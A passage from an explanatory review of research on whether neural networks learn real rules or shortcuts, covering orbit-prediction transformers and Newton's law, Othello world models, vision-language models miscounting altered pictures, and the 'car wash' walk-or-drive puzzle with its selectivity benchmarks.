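The same search found Newton's law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

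The network's predictions clearly don't follow Newton's law, but the five formulas don't show that it contains five other laws. The five samples were random draws from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The formulas for samples 2 and 5 are also nearly flat, since cos(cos(x)) always lies between 0.54 and 1, while the true force varies almost 20,000-fold with distance alone across the simulated orbits, which range from 0.3 to 42 AU. Probably no short formula fitted the predictions well, and the search returned a different poor one each time.

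The researchers also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path and about ten of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training text certainly included Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and current models are much stronger.

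### An internal board built from local rules

Researchers have studied the same question for longer in Othello, a two-player board game. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The networks in these studies receive only a list of the squares played.

Early evidence suggested that neural networks reconstruct the system that produced their training data. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It can't have memorised the games, because the rate was still only 0.02% for a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

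Li and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict the contents of each square from the network's activations. At best, it was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when it used an untrained network's activations. They also edited the activations until the classifier's output showed that one disc had changed, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the new board. These predictions averaged 0.12 errors, whereas the old predictions would have averaged 2.68 on the new board. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

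The classifier in that study had to be nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a weighted sum is enough if the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found that seven different language models trained on Othello learn very similar board features.

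The network computes the board in a less tidy way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If a disc has just been played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. This rule is a heuristic because the new disc may have trapped discs along another line instead. It also applies only to this part of the board. The earlier researchers concluded that the network had learned a bag of heuristics, much like the arithmetic neurons in the previous section.

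Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to each neuron's activity. The questions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. The other neurons may follow longer rules or no rules at all.

The researchers also switched off the neurons for particular patterns of discs that make a move legal. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did. The rules therefore matter, but the network usually has other ways to find the move.

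A network can have both an internal board and a bag of heuristics, because many local rules can together produce a fairly accurate board. It is still unclear whether the network would use that board for anything except choosing legal moves.

### Grouping boards by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran their probe on five types of network trained on Othello. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. Its score for distinguishing between different boards was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. All five networks scored lower on different boards with the same legal moves, so they tended to treat such boards alike.

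Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one.

This is roughly what the training rewards. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separated the weight changes in a network trained to predict Othello moves according to which predictions caused them. Predicting the next move pushed the network to represent the squares that affected that move, but had no clear effect on how it represented the others. The network still learned the other squares, though less reliably, because they matter for later moves and the same weights process every stage of the game, so what the network learns at one stage carries over to others.

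The training games also matter. A network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a related finding that a network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this problem. Random games cover far more positions, but there were also more than a hundred times as many of them, so variety may not be the only reason.

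### The reply: smoother inputs and a shorter memory

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued that the orbit network had not learned Newton's law because of how it was built and trained, and they changed three things.

They began with the bins. Two neighbouring bins are almost the same place, but each starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from data that they are close. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained, a weighted sum of these numbers recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Since gravity depends on distance, a poor map makes the force hard to compute. Experiments with simple waves showed how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

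1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. A developer can therefore reduce the shortfall by using fewer bins, or avoid the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

The poor map can't be the whole explanation, because the original network predicted positions almost perfectly. Its later layers must have corrected for much of the disorder. Liu and colleagues accept that the map might be stored in a nonlinear form that their method would miss.

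When a network predicts positions as ordinary numbers and feeds its predictions back in as inputs, small errors build up, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly off into space. Bins limit this by restricting the possible outputs, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues instead kept ordinary numbers and added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict the correct next position from a slightly wrong history. With a well-chosen amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of training data tested.

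These two changes gave a good predictor, but not one based on force. For that, the researchers had to shorten the context, the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's law needs only the last two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units where gravity gives it an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2. It has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches its true position to three decimal places. A network that receives only two positions has to work out this pull, or something equivalent. With 100 positions, it can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it.

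The table shows how well a weighted sum of the network's activations recovered the force and the measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width.

| Positions in context | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with long contexts also made more accurate long-range forecasts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise.

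### Design choices and inevitable heuristics

The same kind of transformer learned to rely more on either the force or the ellipse depending on its context, so its architecture does not restrict it to one method. If anything, the training objective favoured the ellipse, which predicts better. The researchers obtained a force-based network by withholding the information needed to use the ellipse. Similarly, the recursive model in an earlier section did not copy a digit because it had no access to it.

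The researchers also knew the law in advance, and a context length of two is the natural choice only for someone who knows its form. The version of *From Kepler to Newton* presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, says that such assumptions need little knowledge of the law. That is fair for the assumptions about smoothness and noise, but less so for the context length. A researcher looking for an unknown law who chose the context length by forecasting accuracy would have picked the long context and got the model that fits an ellipse.

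Liu and colleagues also made the task easier than the original by giving every star the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's distance. If the mass varied, the network would need at least three positions to determine the acceleration, instead of two.

Whether the ellipse counts as a shortcut depends on which orbits the network has to predict. Every orbit in these simulations is an ellipse, so the rule never fails there. It would fail for a planet near two stars, where Newton's law still holds. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would handle such unfamiliar cases better, but they did not test this.

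Networks can also learn to control an object without accurately predicting its motion. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that learn to predict a simulated environment and use the predictions to choose actions in tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. The researchers then removed the parts of one system that were trained on reward and planned with its predictions alone. Performance fell sharply in the pendulum and cart tasks when the system had learned from images, but held up when it had received exact positions and velocities.

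### How fair the probe is

The oracle has an advantage in the orbit tests because it receives the masses and velocities, while the network must infer them from positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path, so the network could hardly have inferred it in the main simulations. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by scaling the forces in our solar system so that the masses did not matter. In the larger test, they gave the network two labelled points from every system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The fitted law was still wrong (m₁ ÷ e^r), so the lack of information about mass probably does not explain the failure.

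A harder objection is that the same information can take different forms. An ellipse, the planet's place on it and the star's mass together determine the velocity and the acceleration. A network that stores orbits this way might have most of the information it needs and still learn the force poorly from a few examples. A low score on the probe therefore shows that the network does not readily generalise by Newtonian state, but not that the information is absent. The readouts that Liu and colleagues used show that the force is present in the activations, but not that the network would use it in a new task. They did not run the inductive bias probe on their own networks.

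The Othello results give another reason for caution, because probe scores did not always predict performance. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 for respecting state and 0.84 for distinguishing it, at least as well as the trained one. Yet when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to identify which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Across all the networks, though, they report that better probe scores generally went with better performance on such questions.

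Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting and force learning separately in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the bins and the long context but also trained the network to output physical quantities such as angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved its forecasts, even though the part that output angular momentum was not used to make them. But networks that became better at outputting physical quantities did not always become better at long-range forecasts.

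## Counting legs and stripes in altered pictures

A model can give the correct number of legs for a dog in a photograph without counting them, because nearly all dogs have four. To test whether a model counts, researchers alter the picture so that the usual number is wrong.

Researchers have done this with vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. An image encoder passes the picture's features to a language model, which combines them with the question and writes the answer. The language model has learned from a huge amount of text, in which dogs have four legs and the Adidas logo has three stripes.

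### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, built a test of 464 pictures, each shown at three sizes. For the animals, they had an image generator draw familiar species from the side and then add one leg. They checked the results by hand and kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also used generators to alter logos on cars and athletes' shoes. The generators had a similar weakness, and one often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five. Computer code drew the flags, boards, optical illusions and grids.

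The researchers tested five leading models from early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly, but they averaged only 17% accuracy on the test pictures. In the table, the expected answer is the usual one or, for the grids, the number that would fit the surrounding cells.

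| Task | Alteration | Right | Expected but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | One leg added | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | A stripe, ring or other element changed | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | One added or removed | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | Right answer reversed in half the pictures | 51% | 49% |
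| Grids of dots or tally marks | One cell breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

The overall average slightly overstates the models' performance, because the illusions are yes-or-no questions and half of them are unaltered. The average on the other six tasks was 11%.

### Why poor eyesight is not enough

About 83% of all answers were wrong and 76% were the expected wrong answer, so roughly nine in ten errors were predictable. As in the experiments with planted cues, random errors would not have matched the expected answer so often. Larger pictures made little difference, with accuracy at 15% for the smallest size and 18% for the largest.

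A model that answers "four" for a five-legged animal may have overlooked a leg rather than relied on the usual number. Pictures with a part missing are more informative, because overlooking a leg can't explain why a model answers "four" for a three-legged animal. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of generated pictures, one ordinary and one altered. When the alteration removed a part, the models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time. When it added parts, they did so 22% to 36% of the time.

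### Instructions, backgrounds and names

Vo and colleagues then changed the instructions or the pictures to find out what would make the models count.

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.1% |
| Model told to ignore prior knowledge and use only what is visible | 18.9% |
| Model asked to double-check its answer | 19.8% |
| Background removed | 38.1% |
| Subject's name written above the picture | 12.6% |

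Telling the models to look carefully hardly helped. On the animal pictures, even asking them to locate each leg and count the legs one by one raised accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

Removing the background helped much more. The researchers cut animals and logos out of their surroundings and redrew the flags and boards to look less familiar. The share of answers that wrongly gave the usual number fell from 76% to 35%. Right answers made up about half of this difference and other wrong numbers made up the rest, so the models often miscounted even when they did not give the usual number.

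Writing "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion" above the picture made the models less accurate. Naming the subject in the question had a similar effect on the two models tested this way. For o4-mini, accuracy on chess pieces fell from 44% to 16%.

### Lost detail, strong expectations or too little effort

These results fit more than one explanation. The image encoder may discard the extra leg before the language model can use it. The language model may receive that detail but rely more on what it learned from text. Or the model may be able to count but answer as soon as it recognises the animal.

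To test whether the encoder loses the detail, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features in a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The full model almost always answered "four", so it was right 50% of the time, which is chance. A classifier trained on the language model's last layer was right 89% of the time, so most of the information had survived to that layer.

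This is good evidence against the encoder explanation, but the five-legged animals were edited pictures, so the classifier may partly have detected traces of the editing. A version with four or five plain rectangles avoids this problem. In that version, the classifier reached 99% and the full model only 66%. Rectangles have no usual number, so this small model counted poorly even without a misleading expectation.

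The written names show that knowledge linked to words can influence the answer, but recognising the subject in the picture is enough to mislead the models. Accuracy barely changed when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" in the question with "animal". Making the subject harder to recognise, by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 percentage points. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports a larger effect on four of Vo's tasks, where flipping the picture and renaming the subject in the question raised the average accuracy of 14 models from 11.6% to 20.7%.

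A model can evidently form an expectation from the picture itself, as well as from text. Vo and colleagues invented the grid patterns, so no model could have read about them, yet 56% of the wrong answers on the grids matched the surrounding cells.

The best evidence that some models can count but often answer without counting comes from Molmo, a family of models that can mark each object's position before giving a total. Two Molmo models marked positions for 39% of questions that began "How many" and 63% of those that began "Count", and their accuracy was 29% with the first wording and 45% with the second. When they marked positions on the animal pictures, one model was right 83% of the time and the other 90%. Moondream, which has only 2 billion weights, had to list a position for every leg. It scored 74% on the animals, while the five leading models averaged 2%.

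Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for o4-mini, which still miscounted after it mostly stopped giving the usual number of legs. The researchers showed it examples of four-legged and five-legged animals and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only to 8%. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%.

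The evidence from attention, a measure of how strongly a model draws on each part of the picture, is similarly mixed. In two models that Alzahrani and colleagues examined, the parts to be counted received 20% and 35% more attention when the answer was right. But artificially increasing this attention raised accuracy by an average of only 3.3 points across 14 models, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. Vo and colleagues found a model that attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo but answered "four".

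The evidence is strongest against the idea that the encoder discards the detail. The other two explanations can both be true, since a confident expectation makes a model less likely to locate and count the parts. Some models also count badly when they do count, and better instructions cannot fix that.

### Why the usual count is a good guess

On ordinary photographs, relying on the usual number is often more accurate than counting. A count can go wrong because one of a dog's legs is hidden behind another, or because a table leg looks like part of the dog. As an invented example, suppose that one dog picture in 1,000 shows a five-legged dog, and that a model counts correctly 98% of the time, with every miscount of a four-legged dog coming out as five. Among 100,000 pictures, the model would count five legs on 98 of the 100 five-legged dogs, but also on 1,998 of the 99,900 four-legged ones,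 so a count of five would be right less than 5% of the time. Always answering "four" would be right for 99.9% of all the pictures, compared with 98% for counting.

Training therefore does little to teach a model to count the legs of a familiar animal. Captions may not help much either, because people seldom mention what is obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) lists counting among the skills that training text under-represents for this reason. Common tests can also reward answers that ignore the picture. *DatBench* (2026) found that models could answer up to 70% of the questions in some image tests without the image.

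People also rely on the usual number when they get only a glimpse. Vo and colleagues tested 78 people. Those who saw an altered animal for 0.2 seconds gave the right number 50% of the time and the usual one 34% of the time. With two seconds, they gave the right number 94% of the time and the usual one 5% of the time. People relied less on expectation when they had longer to look, whereas the models tested in 2025 mostly gave the usual number even when the picture was clear.

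### Newer models, with and without tools

GPT-5, released later in 2025, scored 31% on Vo's test. It got 85% of the chess questions right but 5% of the leg questions. The models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 92% on ordinary pictures and 50% on altered ones. The majority answer among 25 people was right for 98% of the altered pictures. When the models were wrong, they chose the usual count 77% of the time. They had four options, so random errors would have matched the usual count about a third of the time.

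Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures. In this study the models normally answered without reasoning first. Letting four of them reason raised accuracy by 3.8 points on average, and warning all the models that some pictures were altered raised it by 4.3 points.

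Models still make mistakes about missing parts in real photographs. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited 452 photographs to remove one essential part of an object in each, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar. In October 2026, they asked nine models whether the part was visible.

| Viewer | Part present | Part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% |
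| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% |
| People | 100.0% | 97.6% |

The lowest of the nine scores on removed parts was 39.6%. This test requires no counting, so difficulty with larger numbers can't explain the errors. The models had no tools for zooming in, but the researchers gave them a simulated report from an object detector that had not found the part. Every model improved, but 44% to 85% of each model's original errors remained.

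Cropping and zooming help some models, but not reliably. When o4-mini had these tools on Vo's test, its accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%, partly because it used them on just 30% of questions. It was right 52% of the time when it used them, though it may have chosen easier pictures. On the animals, it was right only 8% of the time even with the tools.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave models ready-made close-ups of the altered part instead of leaving the choice to them. The more helpful type of close-up raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8, both from about 47%. Of six open models, only one improved, by half a point. On counting questions, enlarged views lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average. The prompts deliberately reminded the models of what is normally true, which made the test harder than ordinary use. *Blind-Spots-Bench*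 (2026), a set of 235 questions meant to be easy for people, also found no consistent benefit from tools or larger models.

Models now have little trouble with some altered pictures. GPT-5 can count the pieces on most altered chessboards. In *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025), the model correctly counted the legs of a six-legged cat, the stripes on a two-striped shoe and a seven-striped flag, and the pieces on a nearly empty chessboard. The test used only these four simple drawings, and the cat drawing included the words "Count carefully!" The 2026 models also give the usual number much less often than the 2025 models did on Vo's test, although the pictures and question formats differ. They still have this problem with realistic pictures, especially when something familiar is missing.

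## Everyday advice and word problems: when an obvious detail overrides the facts that matter

Models can also give the usual answer to an unusual question when the question is only text. In February 2026 a puzzle spread on social media. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. The person who started the trend had asked four chat assistants, and all four recommended walking.

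In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) put the question to each model ten times for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Each time, the model chose "walk" or "drive" and gave a reason. Five models chose "drive", the correct answer, every time, 15 chose it some of the time and 33 never did. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok-4 were among the five, while GPT-5 was right seven times and GPT-5.2 was never right. Of 10,000 people who faced the same choice, 71.5% chose "drive".

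### Why most assistants said walk

The wrong answers gave similar reasons: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking is more efficient, saves fuel and is better for the environment. One model's answer, quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, added that starting the car and finding a parking space would take longer than walking.

All of this is good advice for most short trips. If someone wants a coffee or a newspaper, distance is usually the main consideration, so a model that goes by distance will usually be right. The core feature, whether the errand needs the car, seldom changes the answer, and training text probably contains few examples in which it does. The question also includes the distance but not the need for the car.

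Some models answered "drive" for reasons that had nothing to do with washing the car. In every run, the answer from Perplexity's Sonar included the argument that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Its conclusion was "drive" in a first single test and "walk" in all ten later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, even though its answer mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in.

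### The same curve with and without the need for a car

A single answer therefore reveals little about how a model weighs the distance against the need for the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this in seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. They made each model answer immediately and compared the probabilities of the two possible words:

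score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive score favours walking. A score of 2.2, for example, means that "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive".

The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in two kinds of question. One was about getting a car washed, where driving is right at any distance. The other was about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

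| Model | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | First tested distance favouring "drive" to the car wash | The same for the coffee shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.8 | 26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.8 | 17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9 | 8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.4 | 6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3 km | Never |
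| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | 0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

Both scores fell along similar curves as the distance grew, and the car-wash curve was lower. The need for the car therefore added to the other influences on the answer but did not override them. If it had, the car-wash score would have been negative at every distance and would hardly have changed with it. In Qwen3-32B, the need for the car lowered the score at 10 metres from 8.4 to 4.9, which still left "walk" more than a hundred times as probable as "drive". "Drive" became the more probable answer for the car wash only when the distance was long enough to outweigh the remaining preference for walking.

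GPT-OSS-120B favoured "drive" at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It only slightly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to give the right answer. The model did worse on other tests. In Wunderlich's test, where it also had to give a reason, it chose "drive" once in ten tries.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern for filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre. Across the three errands and seven models, the correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80, where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. But any two curves that fall with distance will correlate fairly well, and the gap between these curves was less constant than the researchers suggest. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 8.8 at 10 metres and averaged 4.9 over all distances. None of the car-wash curves was flat, which is stronger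 evidence than the correlation.

A condition can also shift a model's preference enough that it answers correctly across the whole range tested. When the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service needed, five of six models chose the suitable shop at every price, although the strength of their preference still changed with the price.

These scores measure a model's immediate preference, because the models wrote no reasoning first. A model that reasons before answering may account for the need for the car.

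### Selectivity

The usual test asks questions in which the hidden condition applies and counts the right answers. A model can do well on it by noticing that the car must be there, or by saying "drive" to everything. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues also ask a version in which the condition doesn't apply, such as walking or driving to the car wash to buy a gift card. They then compute:

selectivity = chance of the cautious action when the condition applies − chance of the cautious action when it does not

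Driving is the cautious action here because it meets the condition. The table applies the formula to four invented respondents.

| Respondent | Says "drive" to wash the car | Says "drive" to buy a gift card | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "drive" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always says "walk" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Says "drive" at random 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Goes by whether the errand needs the car | 100% | 0% | 1 |

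The usual test uses only the first column of percentages, so the respondent that always says "drive" gets a perfect score. Its average accuracy over both versions is 50%, the same as guessing. (HANS, the sentence test described earlier, exposed BERT's habit of answering "entailment" in much the same way.)

A model can fail by missing a condition that applies or by over-applying one that doesn't. The usual test detects only the first error. It overstates a model's average accuracy over both versions by half the difference between the two error rates:

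overstatement = ½ × (rate of over-applying − rate of missing)

### A hundred pairs of everyday choices

Li and colleagues first tested 14 models on a broad set of 500 prompts. Where a hidden condition applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, but only 61.5% of the time when the condition was that an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70.0% when the misleading detail was strong to 84.3% when it was weak.

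This set could not measure selectivity well, because the versions with and without the condition differed in length by about ten words on average. So the researchers built CORE-100, which has 100 pairs of versions that differ only by a small edit. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" changes the object from one too heavy to carry to one a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on each answer and the edit reversed the answer. Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026.

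| Respondent | Cautious action when the condition applies | Cautious action when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

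(Li and colleagues calculated selectivity from unrounded figures.)

All ten models over-applied conditions more often than they missed them, so the usual test, which uses only the versions with the condition, overstated every model's accuracy. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 91.6% on those versions but 80.5% across both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the usual test and fourth on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, Claude usually chose the cautious action in both versions.

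Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the raters, but the comparison favours the raters because the researchers used their answers to choose the scenarios, discarding those on which people disagreed. At least four of five raters agreed on every remaining version, so their selectivity could not have been below 0.60. New raters, whose answers had not been used to choose the scenarios, would probably have scored lower than 0.87.

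The car-wash type was still the hardest. On its 16 scenarios, the models chose the cautious action 73% of the time when the condition applied, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other types. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Accuracy on this type varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, GPT-5.4 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

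Adding a clause that stated the condition outright, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry, mainly helped the models that had been missing it. Llama 4 Scout did 16 percentage points better with this clause than with an irrelevant one of similar length. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect, so the models were responding to the meaning of the added words.

### The cost of each mistake

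Selectivity weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse in practice. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, but someone who drives there to get a gift card still gets it. A model that is unsure whether a condition applies may therefore do well to assume it does.

Suppose that missing a condition is ten times as harmful as over-applying one, and that both versions of each question are equally common. DeepSeek R1 missed 3.6% of conditions and over-applied 12.1%, for a harm score of 10 × 3.6 + 12.1 = 48.1 per hundred pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 missed none and over-applied 18.4%, for a score of 18.4. By this measure Opus 4.6 gave much better advice, although R1 was more selective. But most short trips don't need a car, so over-application would come up more often in real use than in CORE-100.

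Selectivity is still a reasonable measure of reasoning because it shows how much a model's answers depend on the condition. The harm that wrong answers might do has to be assessed separately.

### What prompting changed

Soon after the puzzle spread, Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) tested ways of helping Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve a version in which the distance was 100 metres. With no extra instructions, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials. Adding details about the user, including the car's model and where it was parked, raised accuracy to 30%. Instructions to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result raised it to 85%, and combining the two gave 95%. Jo suggests that the structured instructions helped because they made the model state the goal before answering.

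*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, found that this benefit can disappear in longer prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 100 of 100 trials when given the structured instructions alone. When the same instructions were included in longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it was right in 0% of trials with one prompt and 30% with another.

Neither study asked about an errand that didn't need the car, so a higher score could simply reflect a stronger preference for "drive". The follow-up partly addressed this by checking the explanations. All 100 correct answers to the short prompt mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of the six correct answers to the longer prompt did.

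Li and colleagues tested three general instructions on four models using CORE-100. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04, but chance could easily explain any improvement in the other 11 combinations of model and instruction.

Listing the conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's results when a condition applied, but made it over-apply conditions about five percentage points more often. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the question was missing. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, though its score on the usual test hardly changed.

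On the earlier set of 500 prompts, the share that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten tries rose from 51.2% to 57.8% with the instruction to list conditions. The gain came from prompts without a hidden condition. On prompts with one, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

Grading can distort such results too. The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions described the hidden condition, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where the condition did not apply. It made no mistakes when the instructions gave only the question, the right answer and the response.

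### Noticing a condition and acting on it

A model that recommends walking may fail to represent that the errand needs the car, or may represent it but give it too little weight. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) argue for the second explanation in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state whether a prompt had the hidden condition. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

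They then ran each model on a prompt that stated the condition outright and copied part of the model's internal state from that run into a run on the original prompt. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 but had little effect on prompts without the condition. In GPT-OSS-20B, it changed almost nothing.

The word "know" in the title is a little strong. Prompts with and without the condition also differ in wording, and the classifier may have detected some of that difference. Copying the state shows that Qwen3-14B can use the information when a prompt states it explicitly, but it doesn't show that the model inferred it from the original question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the experiment found information about the condition but no way to make the model act on it.

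The same paper found that prompting made models over-apply conditions much more than it did on CORE-100. The two studies used different scenarios. CORE-100's smaller figures are probably more reliable because its pairs were more tightly controlled.

### Newer models and impossible tasks

Models released later in 2026 handle the original question well. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all chose "drive" and explained that the car had to be there. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did the same on another Opper page. Each model answered only once, and by then the question was famous; Claude Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question". These answers do not show how selective the models are or how they handle less familiar errands.

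Models still struggled with less familiar questions in July 2026. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that no plan could fulfil, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request included numbers that could tempt a model to calculate an answer. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and did not go ahead with the task.

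| Model | Passed | Did the task without objecting | Noticed the problem but did the task anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
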